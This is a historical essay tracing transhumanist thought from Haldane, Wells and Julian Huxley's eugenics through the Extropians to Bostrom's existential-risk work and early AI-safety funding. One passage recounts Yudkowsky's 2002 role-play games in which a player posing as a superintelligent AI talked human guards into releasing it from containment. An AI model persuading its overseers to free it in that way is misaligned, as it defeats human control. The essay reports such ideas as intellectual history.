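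Stapledon's debt to Wells was less direct. He wrote to Wells in 1931 that he had read only two of Wells's scientific romances. He explained that he had not acknowledged Wells in the book because nobody records a debt to the air that everyone breathes. A historian applying Skinner's conditions could not detect this sort of influence, though Stapledon had no doubt about it.

Aldous Huxley had lived with Haldane's family for a time as a student, and he based a character in his novel *Antic Hay* (1923) on Haldane. *Brave New World* (1932) began as a parody of one of Wells's utopias. In the novel, state hatcheries grow embryos in bottles and starve the lower castes of oxygen to make them stunted and stupid. Recorded voices teach children in their sleep to be content with their caste, and a drug, soma, relieves any remaining unhappiness.

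It is hard to prove that Huxley took the bottled babies in *Brave New World* from Haldane's *Daedalus*, however likely it seems. A character in Huxley's novel *Crome Yellow* (1921) already predicts that the state will grow its population in rows of bottles, and Haldane did not read *Daedalus* to the Heretics until 1923. But Haldane had written an early version as an Oxford undergraduate before the First World War, and the two men may well have talked about it. Russell also suspected Huxley of borrowing, and complained to his publisher that *Brave New World* merely expanded two chapters of his own book *The Scientific Outlook* (1931). Huxley had nearly finished the novel when that book came out, though he could have read Russell's earlier *Icarus*. These writers moved in so small a circle, and left so much evidence of contact, that such evidence seldom shows who had an idea first.

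Aldous Huxley supported eugenics, although many readers of *Brave New World* assume he opposed it. In the 1920s and 1930s he worried that the less intelligent were having too many children, and in 1934 he supported sterilising people he called mental defectives. But he doubted that a society of only gifted people could work, because nobody would be willing to do the dull jobs. In the novel, the controllers test this by settling 22,000 members of the highest caste on Cyprus. Within six years the settlers are fighting a civil war, and the survivors ask the controllers to take over again.

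### Who read these books later

Some later readers recorded what they had read and when. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free* in 1932. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he later said he kept his patent secret because Wells had shown him what such a reaction would mean. Arthur C. Clarke found *Last and First Men* in a public library as a boy and said no other book had affected his imagination so much. He also called Bernal's book the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made. The physicist Freeman Dyson read *Star Maker* in 1945 and credited it with the idea of surrounding a star with structures that collect its light.

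The interwar writers also had a well-documented influence on opponents of transhumanism. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis read their books and hated them. He said in a 1938 letter that *Last and First Men* and an essay in Haldane's *Possible Worlds*, the collection that contains "The Last Judgment", had provoked him to write his first science fiction novel, whose villain wants humanity to spread from planet to planet forever. Lewis influenced Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics and became a leading opponent of human enhancement. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, notes that Kass acknowledges the debt.

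The influence of Haldane and Bernal on the founders of the transhumanist movement is harder to document. Bell and Taillandier call the two men's work foundational for modern transhumanism and say that it had a huge influence on later futurists. As an example, they cite James Hughes, who in 2004 called transhumanists "descendants of Haldane". Hughes was naming an ancestor, but that does not show that anyone got an idea from Haldane.

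Max More, who helped start the movement in California in 1988, named other sources. According to Bell and Taillandier, he drew on Friedrich Nietzsche, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and he placed himself in a line of American futurists that included Timothy Leary. In 1999 More urged people to "break out of the human chrysalis". Bernal had used the same image for the stage in which surgeons rebuild the body, but it is an obvious image, and More may have thought of it independently.

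The ideas also appeared elsewhere. According to the website Critical Posthumanism, the German scholar Christopher Coenen holds that a nineteenth-century book by Winwood Reade already contained the core of modern transhumanism, including space colonies, immortality and a shared mind. Soft Machines' *Transhumanism has never been modern* agrees that the British scientific left developed many transhumanist themes between the wars, but counts this as one of at least two routes to the present movement.

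### Bostrom's list of ancestors

Bostrom's history is a useful test because he is both a leading transhumanist and a leading writer on extinction, and he names nearly all of these authors. He describes *Daedalus* as a bestseller that prompted a series of discussions, including the books by Russell, Bernal and Stapledon. This is mostly right for the 1920s, since Russell was answering Haldane and Bernal referred to Haldane by name.

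The history is much weaker on what happened afterwards. Bostrom says that in a 1972 book Robert Ettinger, who launched the idea of freezing the dead so that future doctors could revive them, was "continuing the tradition started by Haldane and Bernal". He gives no evidence that Ettinger had read either. Ettinger traced his interest in freezing to a 1931 story in an American science fiction magazine.

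Some details suggest Bostrom came to these writers late. He quotes a long passage from *Daedalus*, so he had certainly seen the text by 2005. But he says Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. Haldane never mentions height, and his two examples of what selection would bring are more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. In the 2005 version, Bostrom also attributes Julian Huxley's famous passage about "transhumanism" to a book from 1927, which he changed to a book from 1957 in the 2011 reprint. He may still have read the interwar writers when he was young, but he does not claim to have. He has told an interviewer that an anthology of German philosophy he picked up in a library in 1989 first got him thinking about such questions.

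In a passage on eugenics, also in the reprint, Bostrom says that progressives as well as racists worried about the gene pool, and he describes the forced sterilisations that followed. He does not add that the same worry appears in *Daedalus*, which he has just praised. A critic can fairly object that this omission makes the intellectual ancestors look less involved in eugenics than they were. But the critic cannot also use the history as proof that Bostrom inherited Haldane's eugenics. If Bostrom knew *Daedalus* only slightly, its eugenics is unlikely to have shaped his views.

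He may still have absorbed some of it indirectly. Bostrom says that after the war, science fiction writers such as Clarke did most of the thinking about how technology could change the human condition. Clarke had certainly read Stapledon, and Stapledon had almost certainly read Haldane. A teenager who read Clarke in the 1970s could therefore have picked up ideas from Haldane's "The Last Judgment" (1927) without having heard of it. This is plausible for many transhumanists, but a historian would need evidence for each one.

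The fear of extinction has similarly mixed sources. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees quotes a 1902 lecture by Wells on the ways humanity might end, so at least one prominent writer on the subject had read Wells. But Bostrom argued in 2002 that preventing extinction could justify overriding a nation's sovereignty, and according to Bell and Taillandier, the forerunner he acknowledged was an American book, Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986).

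## Julian Huxley and the later transhumanist movement

Julian Huxley announced a doctrine called transhumanism in 1951, and the movement that More helped to start in 1988 has the same name. Huxley was one of Britain's most prominent eugenicists, and some critics take this as proof that transhumanism came from eugenics. An opinion piece on the website Seen & Unseen calls transhumanism "just eugenics in a new guise". Several leading transhumanists reply that they share only the name with Huxley.

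### What Huxley meant by transhumanism

Julian Huxley (1887–1975) was Aldous's elder brother. His *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942) combined Darwin's theory with the newer mathematics of genetics. After the war he became the first Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. He wanted UNESCO to adopt an evolutionary philosophy he had been working on since the 1920s. When it refused, he kept promoting the philosophy himself.

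Dunér found the note in which Huxley chose the name "transhumanism." On 11 February 1951, Huxley remembered a line about becoming "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* and wrote, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He liked the prefix because it suggested both transformation and transcendence. He used the word in public that April, in a lecture in Washington, and in 1957 he opened his collection *New Bottles for New Wine* with a short essay on transhumanism. Bostrom originally dated the term to 1927, a common mistake that Dunér thinks arose because Huxley also reissued one of his 1927 books, much revised, in 1957.

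Huxley divided the history of the universe into three phases: matter, life and mind. Each began with a rapid shift to a new kind of organisation and changed faster than the one before. Natural selection had produced every living thing without any purpose, but he believed it could make no more major advances because all other species had reached the limits of their bodies. Humans could still advance because they pass on knowledge as well as genes. Sommer quotes Huxley's description of humanity as the only "trustee, spearhead, or effective agent" of further progress. In the 1957 essay, Huxley called humanity the managing director of the business of evolution.

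Huxley's conclusion depends heavily on how he defined progress. He meant an organism's growing control over its surroundings and independence from them, a standard by which humans obviously rank highest. His colleague Theodosius Dobzhansky thought adaptability was the mark of progress, and bacteria might rank high on that measure.

Many of Huxley's aims were social. He hoped for a united world with enough food and health care for everyone, where people could develop their talents. He described the goal as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Nasser Zakariya, a scholar of rhetoric, therefore reads the "trans-" in "transhumanism" as a crossing of national, cultural and academic boundaries, not as a wish to produce posthumans. Dunér thinks this reading leaves out the biology. In the same essay, Huxley looked forward to an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking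 man, a member of an extinct human species. However, he never used the word "posthuman", and he mostly hoped for kinder and cleverer people.

### Huxley in the Eugenics Society

Huxley became a Fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925 and joined its council in 1931. He was its vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962. He saw eugenics and transhumanism as parts of one programme. In 1936 he predicted that eugenics would belong to "the religion of the future", a phrase he used again fifteen years later when looking for a name.

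In 1936 Huxley also proposed spreading "genes for social virtues", such as altruism and readiness to co-operate. He thought that human heredity was largely antisocial and that this led to conflict and war. Nobody had identified a gene for altruism, so he was guessing that such genes existed. He was more careful about race. In *We Europeans* (1935), which he wrote with the anthropologist Alfred Haddon, he attacked Nazi racial theories.

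In June 1962 Huxley gave the Eugenics Society's Galton Lecture and complained of a "shortage of brains". He argued that modern government and technology had become too complex for minds that had evolved to deal with small, immediate problems. He proposed artificial insemination with frozen sperm from outstanding men, for couples who agreed to it. Such a plan has some arithmetical support, because a small rise in the average test score would produce many more very high scorers. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, raising the average by 1.5 points increases the number of people scoring above 160 from about 32 to about 48 per million. But the calculation does not show that choosing donors would raise the average, or that people with very high scores would govern well.

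Later that year Huxley warned at a London symposium called "Man and His Future" that the genetic quality of the world's population was beginning to fall. He said that medicine was saving people with genetic defects who would once have died, and that fallout from nuclear tests was causing new mutations. Apart from the fallout, eugenicists had been expressing the same fear since Galton.

By then many biologists had lost patience with such schemes. Peter Medawar said in 1959 that nobody knew how to steer human evolution towards a chosen goal. Dobzhansky, who shared Huxley's belief in evolutionary progress, wrote in 1965 that no serious scientist would advocate a programme of genetic improvement before learning much more about human genetics. Alfred Mirsky accused Huxley of ignoring the risk of changing the species irreversibly and doubted that anyone could separate Galton's philosophy from its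 racial and class prejudices. Huxley replied that he had long opposed racist theories, and that genetic improvement could not succeed without social improvement.

Huxley changed his mind about the state. In *If I Were Dictator* (1934) he had favoured a society planned by experts. After the war he wrote much more about individuals, and he wanted a "Fulfilment Society" to replace the welfare state. He said eugenic improvement should come through persuasion and education, not the methods of stock breeders. But he still wanted society to discourage people he considered genetically inferior from having children.

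### Whether Huxley is an ancestor

Paul Weindling, a historian of medicine, sees Huxley as a bridge between the old eugenics and a new one based on molecular biology. Huxley's career fits this well. He joined the Eugenics Society when its members were worrying about the birth rate of the poor, and he became its president six years after James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. But Weindling was writing about eugenics in Britain and, as Dunér points out, not about transhumanism. His evidence extends only to genetic medicine in the 1960s, so it does not by itself connect Huxley to the transhumanism of 1980s California.

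In a 2013 essay on Huxley's transhumanism, the historian Alison Bashford calls him the direct link between eugenics and the present movement. She thinks transhumanists leave eugenics out of their own history. The only real difference she sees between them and Huxley is that he wanted to improve the species, while they want each person to be free to improve themselves.

Andrew Pilsch, a scholar of English, reads Huxley in almost the opposite way to Bashford and blames the 1957 essay for making the individual the unit of transhuman evolution. Huxley's writing supports both readings. In 1957 he wrote that humanity should transcend itself "in its entirety", but in 1951 he had said that people who developed their own personalities were serving the whole cosmic process and need not feel selfish. He had therefore already begun the shift toward the individual that Bashford uses to distinguish him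 from his successors.

Other writers deny any significant link between Huxley and later transhumanism. Elise Bohan, in her 2018 history of the movement, calls the supposed link an error. More says that Huxley never developed his evolutionary view into a philosophical position. Natasha Vita-More, who wrote a *Transhumanist Manifesto* in 1983, says that Huxley wanted people to create a better environment for themselves. These denials count for less than they seem to, because Bohan's, as Dunér notes, is based on the other two. More's claim is also hard to accept, since Huxley spent half a century on the subject, and Vita-More describes only the social half of his doctrine.

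Max More and Natasha Vita-More are much more reliable about what they had read than about how complete Huxley's philosophy was. However complete it was, it cannot have directly influenced people who did not know about it.

### Who cited Huxley and who stopped

The documents Dunér collected suggest that Huxley's ideas reached the movement mainly through other writers. In the 1960s and early 1970s, American writers on the future often cited him. Gerald Feinberg, a physicist who wanted humanity to choose its long-term goals together, used *New Bottles for New Wine* in *The Prometheus Project* (1969). Alvin Toffler used four of Huxley's books in his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), partly to support the claim that change was accelerating. D. S. Halacy, in *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman* (1965), suggested "transhuman", after Huxley's idea, as a good name for a superior being who knows his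 own potential. The psychologist Abraham Maslow told a colleague in 1967 that Huxley had already supplied the word they were looking for, "trans-humanistic". The following year, the *Journal of Humanistic Psychology* reprinted Huxley's 1957 essay.

Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who renamed himself FM-2030, did much to popularise the word "transhuman". He said he must have thought of it while teaching, but the reading lists for his New York courses include Feinberg, Toffler, Halacy and Maslow. All four had drawn on Huxley, and Halacy and Maslow had also used the word. Esfandiary published *Are You a Transhuman?* in 1989, and Max More reviewed it favourably in *Extropy*, the magazine he had co-founded in 1988.

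The word could have passed from Huxley to Halacy and Maslow, then to Esfandiary, and then to More. Written evidence supports the first and last steps. The middle step is only probable, because Esfandiary could have put a book on a reading list without taking the word from it.

In 1990 More published an essay setting out transhumanism as a philosophy. The next year, a glossary in his magazine, *Extropy*, credited "transhuman" to Julian Huxley and "transhumanism" to More. Both attributions were wrong, since Huxley had coined "transhumanism" and borrowed "transhuman". By 1993 the glossary no longer credited anyone with "transhuman". More has since written that the movement learned of Huxley's usage only years after coining the term for itself.

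The glossary shows that someone at *Extropy* had connected Huxley with the subject by 1991 but had probably not read the essay. One possible source is Albert Rosenfeld's *Prolongevity II* (1985), a book about extending life that More had recommended in 1990. Rosenfeld mentions "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'", which would explain why the glossary credited Huxley with that word and not with "transhumanism". More may well have coined "transhumanism" independently. Dunér does not rule this out, and others had come up with the word on their own before More. The French engineer Jean Coutrot used *transhumanisme* in 1937 for a plan to unite different kinds of humanism, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall used the English word in 1940.

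Dunér thinks transhumanists stopped mentioning Huxley because they saw themselves as new and had little interest in predecessors, though embarrassment about his eugenics may also have been part of the reason. Robert Ettinger, for example, wrote about "transhumanity" in *Man into Superman* (1972) and later could not remember where he had met the word. He dismissed Wells and Stapledon as old-fashioned, and called Maslow, who was almost his contemporary, crude. But he quoted the surgeon Alexis Carrel, a eugenicist who had recommended in 1935 that the state gas certain criminals, so he was probably not trying to hide the eugenic past.

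### The shared story of evolution

Dunér's case for continuity rests mostly on a shared story about evolution, whether or not the movement took the word "transhumanism" from Huxley. Huxley and the later transhumanists both held that the human species is unfinished, that evolution has sped up, and that people must now take charge of it. She points out that this story departs from Darwin's theory, which gives no species a special role. Transhumanists who tell it therefore did not get it from standard biology.

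Some of Huxley's ideas closely resemble those of later transhumanists. Huxley compared humanity to an adolescent who had to accept adult responsibilities, and both More and Bostrom have written about humanity growing up. In the 1960s Huxley described life as "anti-entropic", meaning that it moves towards order while the physical world tends towards disorder. More later used "extropy", as the opposite of entropy, for a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve. Like Huxley, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into accelerating phases, but his scheme has more phases and ends with intelligent matter.

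These parallels are too common to prove much. In 1784 Immanuel Kant had already described enlightenment as humanity's coming of age, and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had explained life in terms of negative entropy in a widely read book of 1944. The statement that humans are evolution become conscious of itself is a better clue, because its attribution to Huxley makes it much easier to trace than a general optimism. The French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used it often and always credited Huxley, and John David Garcia, an American futurist, quoted it from Huxley in *The Moral Society* (1971).

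Teilhard is also Huxley's most serious rival as a source for the later movement. He believed evolution was carrying humanity towards a final union with Christ, and he had a large following in the United States by the 1960s. Huxley could not accept the theology, but he wrote the foreword to the English edition of Teilhard's main book and explained many of his own ideas there. An American who read the book in 1970 would therefore have had trouble saying which of the two had influenced him. Dunér shows that Huxley had published nearly all of his transhumanist ideas before he met Teilhard in 1946 and borrowed mainly vocabulary from him, although some scholars think the ideas themselves came from Teilhard.

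### Immortality, self-alteration and machine minds

The later movement also wanted things that Huxley had not asked for. Huxley thought that people would like longer lives, but he hoped transhumanism would make death easier to accept, because a person who died would have contributed to something larger. Ettinger wanted to avoid dying, so he promoted freezing the dead.

Eugenics also can change only future generations. Ettinger complained that earlier believers in eugenics had expected change to come much too slowly, and he wanted improvements for people already alive. In the 1990s transhumanists began to defend morphological freedom, the right to alter one's own body or leave it alone. Changes such as an implanted chip are not passed on to children. Huxley came closest to this focus on living people in his enthusiasm for drugs that might improve experience, though he was too worried about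 his own mental health to try the ones his brother took.

Huxley differed most from later transhumanists on machines. On a visit to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1933, he saw an early mechanical computer and admired it as a labour-saving device for brains. At the London symposium in 1962, the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested that people might one day plug their minds into one another, and Huxley said he was greatly interested. But Dunér finds that Huxley never proposed combining humans with machines himself, and he had only a dim idea of what computers would do. Other people extended his ideas to computers. The computer scientist John Kemeny, for example, took what Huxley and Wells had written about symbiosis between organisms and applied it to people and computers.

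Transhumanist politics changed as well. Huxley believed in planning, population control and the careful management of nature, and in 1961 he helped found the World Wildlife Fund. *Extropy* promised free markets and material abundance, and Dunér describes many transhumanists of that period as dismissive of environmental problems.

Only some transhumanist arguments still depend on the shared story. Kurzweil would have much less reason to expect an intelligent universe if he gave up the idea that evolution leads from matter to mind and then to such a universe. The argument for curing ageing does not need this idea at all, because it is enough that old people get ill and die and that most of them want to avoid this.

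### Liberal eugenics and Levin's objection

Transhumanists who reject Huxley's eugenics often defend the similar-sounding "liberal eugenics", the view that parents, not the state, should be free to select or alter their children's genes. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended it under that name in a 1998 article and a 2004 book. For example, a couple who both carry the gene variant for cystic fibrosis might have several embryos tested and choose one that will not develop the disease. No official tells them to do this, and another couple may refuse the test.

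Defenders say that such a choice differs in kind from the old policies because parents are thinking of their own child, not the nation's stock, and can say no. They add that different parents will want different things, so nobody imposes a single standard on the population. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom edited in 2003, describes the eugenics of forced sterilisation as entirely contrary to what transhumanists believe.

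The philosopher Susan Levin rejects this defence in *Posthuman Bliss?* (2021), arguing that transhumanists cannot disown British and American eugenics merely by condemning compulsion. Eugenics never relied on compulsion alone. Galton wanted it to become a kind of religion that people would follow willingly, Osborn relied on free choice, and Huxley ended up relying on consent. All three believed that some people's heredity was much better than other people's and that everyone had a duty to the future to act on this. Levin finds the same ranking and sense of duty in present-day writing on enhancement.

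The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents who can choose among possible children ought to choose the one likely to have the best life. In 2008 he and Ingmar Persson went further. They feared that clever people would soon be able to kill millions, and argued that if anyone developed a safe way to make people morally better, its use should probably be obligatory.

A liberal eugenicist can answer that a moral duty does not justify a law. Most people think a pregnant woman should not smoke, but very few would send her to prison for it. This answers Savulescu's first argument but not his second, in which he claims the danger is great enough to justify compulsion. A transhumanist who believes in free choice has to reject the second, and many would.

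Other objections do not depend on history. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a child can rebel against her upbringing but cannot revise genes her parents picked, so the choice gives one generation a new kind of power over the next. Another worry is that free choices can together have the same effect as a policy that nobody voted for. In 1990 about 116 boys were born in South Korea for every 100 girls, because many couples shared their society's preference for sons and doctors could tell them the sex of a fetus. The government had not helped parents select boys and had already banned such tests.

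The Korean case seriously weakens the claim that private choice protects variety, but it does not show whether transhumanists got their views from Huxley, since Korean parents could prefer sons without his influence. Levin's evidence does not settle that question either. She shows that two groups reason alike about children, which is good grounds for criticising both, but the later group may have reached the argument independently. Her objection also does not apply to transhumanists who only want to alter themselves. They are not trying to influence who has children or which genes are passed on, so they are not practising liberal eugenics or any other kind.

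### Huxley's fears

If Bashford is right that the movement inherited nearly everything from Huxley, that inheritance would help explain the techno-utopian vision but very little of the techno-apocalyptic one, even though Huxley had many fears. He wrote that any scientist who looked closely at the world was bound to prophesy doom "unless we do certain things". He named the hydrogen bomb, capitalism, nationalism and overpopulation as the four horsemen of an "evolutionary apocalypse". An essay in Aeon also uses the word "apocalypse" for Galton's fear of a society overwhelmed by the unfit, which Huxley shared.

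Huxley came closest to the present worry about AI in 1969, when he and the conservationist Max Nicholson described a human "Frankenstein tendency" to lose control of inventions. They meant that technology was developing faster than people could foresee its effects, so that poor human judgement, rather than a machine with aims of its own, would bring on a disaster.

Huxley's answer to nearly every danger was more intelligence. He thought that people were building bombs and ruining the planet because their brains were not good enough, and that better brains would save them. Transhumanists who came to fear superintelligent AI were afraid of what a much better brain would do, so they had to reject the remedy Huxley trusted most and must have found their reasons elsewhere.

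## From transhumanist circles to research on AI risk

Some of the people who first warned about superintelligent AI had earlier wanted to build it as fast as possible, and others belonged to groups that looked forward to it. This is the best-documented link between the techno-utopian and techno-apocalyptic visions. They argued constantly on mailing lists and personal websites, and much of what they wrote still has its original date, so historians need memoirs less here than when they trace the word "transhumanism".

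### The Extropians and their successors

More and a fellow student, Tom W. Bell, started the magazine *Extropy* in Los Angeles in 1988. An Extropy Institute and an email list, Extropians, followed in the early 1990s. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, who used the list's archives, credit the Extropians with bringing together people who had been organising separately around space travel, freezing the dead and nanotechnology. By nanotechnology they mostly meant still-hypothetical machines that could build things atom by atom.

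The early Extropians were libertarians, and most of them wanted private firms to take over even defence, policing and money. More's co-founder proposed a community in international waters, with free trade and offshore banks but no state. More had greater hopes for space settlements because he expected the Earth to remain "statist".

Some members disliked these politics. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to people with other political views and tried to make transhumanism respectable in universities. Bostrom thought the state should subsidise enhancements that did good and ban harmful ones, a policy More could not have accepted. In 2005 Bostrom became director of the new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Until it closed in 2024, its staff studied how to enhance human beings and how to prevent their extinction.

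### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky joined the Extropians' list as a teenager. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", he complained about disease, old age, hunger and 150,000 deaths a day. He declared that people could end all of it just by building something smarter than themselves, which could then solve any remaining problems.

He was already very afraid that nanotechnology might make a world-destroying war possible, so he wanted AI to arrive first. He did not fear AI itself, because he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He reasoned that if nothing was really right or wrong, building AI could do no real harm.

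In 2000 Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence. While planning the work, Yudkowsky began to ask how a programmer could give such a machine good goals, at first only as insurance in case he was wrong about morality. In 2001 the institute published his report *Creating Friendly AI*. He still wanted to build the machine, but he now thought its designers had to get its goals right.

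Yudkowsky described the change in a series of blog posts in 2008. He wrote that it happened gradually, over two or three years after 2000, and that the AI he had wanted to build could have destroyed the world. The posts alone would be weak evidence, because people who tell conversion stories have a motive to make their former selves look foolish. But the essays from 1996 to 2001 survive, and readers can follow the change in them.

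Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence grew directly out of his hopes for it. He would probably not have spent years on the goals of a superintelligence if he had not been planning to build one. He came to believe that making one safely would be harder than he had thought, but he still held the same view of what a safe one could do.

He also ran an email list called SL4, short for Shock Level 4, a name taken from his scale of how strange a future people could discuss calmly. People at level 0 were comfortable with the technology around them, those at level 2 with interplanetary travel and very long lives, and those at level 4 with the singularity and the end of life as we know it. A profile in the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) describes the early institute as essentially this list, whose few subscribers included Extropians and researchers who hoped to create AGI.

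In 2002 Yudkowsky claimed on the list that a superintelligent AI could talk a human guard into releasing it from a sealed computer. He offered to play the AI himself, using only typed messages, and two people who had been sure they would refuse let him out. The games show that subscribers to a list for enthusiasts were by then worrying about whether an AI could be contained. They are weak evidence about machines because both players were human, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the two guards.

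In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog run by the economist Robin Hanson, another Extropian, with support from the Future of Humanity Institute. His posts became the core of LessWrong when it opened in 2009. Most were about how to reason well, and many readers came for that.

### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom wrote about the hope and the fear together from early in his career, without a conversion like Yudkowsky's. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) built both into its definition of existential risk, which covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction. The paper sorted such disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

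| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem |
| Crunch | Humans survive but never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumans arise, but achieve only a narrow part of what would be desirable | One mind copied into a computer takes over and arranges the world to suit itself |
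| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything of value | Beings that never play or rest outcompete all the others |

Of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, only bangs have to kill everyone. The other three make sense only to someone who already has a view about posthumans. Suppose people go on living much as they do now for another million years, in peace and good health, and never find a way to change themselves further. Leon Kass, who opposes human enhancement, might call that a triumph, but Bostrom would call it a crunch. He says explicitly that failing to develop the technology for such changes would be an existential disaster.

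The paper also came out of the transhumanist network. Bostrom presented an early version at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a group devoted to nanotechnology, and published it in a journal that the World Transhumanist Association had started. He cites *Extropy* and its website, refers readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for more about badly programmed superintelligence, and thanks Brian Atkins for comments. Historians lack this kind of evidence of contact between Haldane and the later transhumanists.

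Critics object that such a definition commits everyone who studies the subject to one group's values. *Democratising Risk* says that the field measures catastrophe by the loss of enormous amounts of value, on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not share. *Endgame Philosophy* argues that Bostrom set the threshold far too high, so that planetary-scale suffering falls into a lesser category if humanity can recover. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable, but he did rank disasters in a way that guides where people put their effort.

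The criticism is strong against the crunches but much weaker against the bangs, because a person who finds posthumans repellent still has every reason to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague that would kill everyone. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the classes and replaced Bostrom's earlier term "posthumanity" with "technological maturity" as the goal that humanity might fail to reach. Someone can want technological maturity without wanting to become posthuman, but it is still a techno-utopian goal.

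The 2002 paper is less cautious about AI than its later reputation suggests. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he ranked badly programmed superintelligence only fourth among the bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, including superintelligence, which he argued could help build defences against nanotechnology if it arrived early. Yudkowsky had wanted to build superintelligence quickly for nearly the same reason.

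Bostrom considered the argument that accelerationists now make. If a desirable future has to include the people alive today, then a delay of eighty years would itself be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead. On this view, the 150,000 deaths a day are already part of such a disaster. Bostrom did not say whether he accepted the argument. Yudkowsky gives the same number, but anyone could have taken it from population statistics, so the match does not show a connection between the two.

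### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to calculate how much people would lose by delaying space settlement. His most conservative estimate assumes ordinary biological humans. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ people, about as many as Earth does now, 10²³ people could be alive at once.

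If each of these 10²³ people lived for a century, or about 3.2 billion seconds, about 3 × 10¹³ people would die and be replaced every second (10²³ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁹)). Every second of delay therefore prevents more than ten trillion possible lives. If people were simulated on computers instead of having bodies, Bostrom's figure would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, although this argument seems to favour speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled universe lasted one billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of it. Raising the chance of ever settling it by one percentage point would be worth just as much. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Real delays would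 last years or decades, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify them.

Bostrom reaches a different answer for people who care only about those who already exist or will exist anyway. For them, the ten trillion lives are no loss, because never being born deprives nobody of anything. Extinction in 2003 would have taken perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people, a loss he places in the same range as those from poverty and disease. But if some of the living had even a 1 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy billions of years in space, they would have a great deal to gain from speed as well as safety, since old age might kill them first.

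So the same hope can justify either caution or haste, depending on whose lives count. This is good evidence for Torres's view that the disagreement is a family dispute, at least among people who reason as Bostrom does. Later writers have largely forgotten the case for haste. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they usually use the phrase for what would be lost through extinction, although Bostrom coined it for what is lost through delay.

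The calculation depends on several doubtful assumptions, including that people can fill every star system and that people not yet born matter morally. Someone who fears AI only for the sake of people now alive doesn't need any of these assumptions.

### The passage on "dysgenic" pressures

Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are his) among the possible crunches. He writes that an advanced society may need enough intellectually talented people, and that such people seem to have fewer children in some places. If this continued long enough, humans might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species, which he names *homo philoprogenitus*, "lover of many offspring".

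He then gives reasons not to worry much. Intelligence test scores had risen dramatically over the previous century (the Flynn effect), though researchers had not settled whether the rise reflected real gains. He also expects that parents will soon be able to give their children genes linked to intelligence, health and long life. His main reason is that human evolution is so slow that other technologies will make the question irrelevant long before birth rates have a significant effect. He also considers crunches in general much less likely than bangs.

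The passage resembles the eugenicists' argument from birth rates in specific ways, giving talent, heredity and fertility the same roles. Bostrom gives no source for the claim about who has fewer children and does not ask whether schooling or wealth could explain the difference. Critics have more reason to distrust the passage because he had sent a racist email about intelligence to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996.

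But the paper depends very little on the passage. Without it, Bostrom's list of crunches would be one item shorter, and his definition, his 25 per cent figure and his advice about superintelligence would all stand. He dismisses the eugenic fear but keeps something closer to the eugenic promise, since he lists genetic selection by parents as part of the answer.

### Money for DeepMind and OpenAI

The network mattered to the AI industry partly because it introduced researchers to investors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave money to the Singularity Institute and supported its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In the online discussion *R.U. Sirius and Jay Cornell, Transcendence* (Sirius and Cornell, 2015), Sirius traces the World Transhumanist Association's magazine, *h+*, to a stranger who approached him at a party in Thiel's San Francisco mansion before the summit. He thinks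 this was early in 2008, but the nearest summits were in September 2007 and October 2008, so he is probably off by some months.

Shane Legg, who had written on SL4 in its early years, founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at that year's summit and used the visit to meet Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested early. He had become alarmed about AI after reading Yudkowsky, whose institute he also funded, and has said that he invested in DeepMind partly to have some influence over safety. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was the greatest risk of the century.

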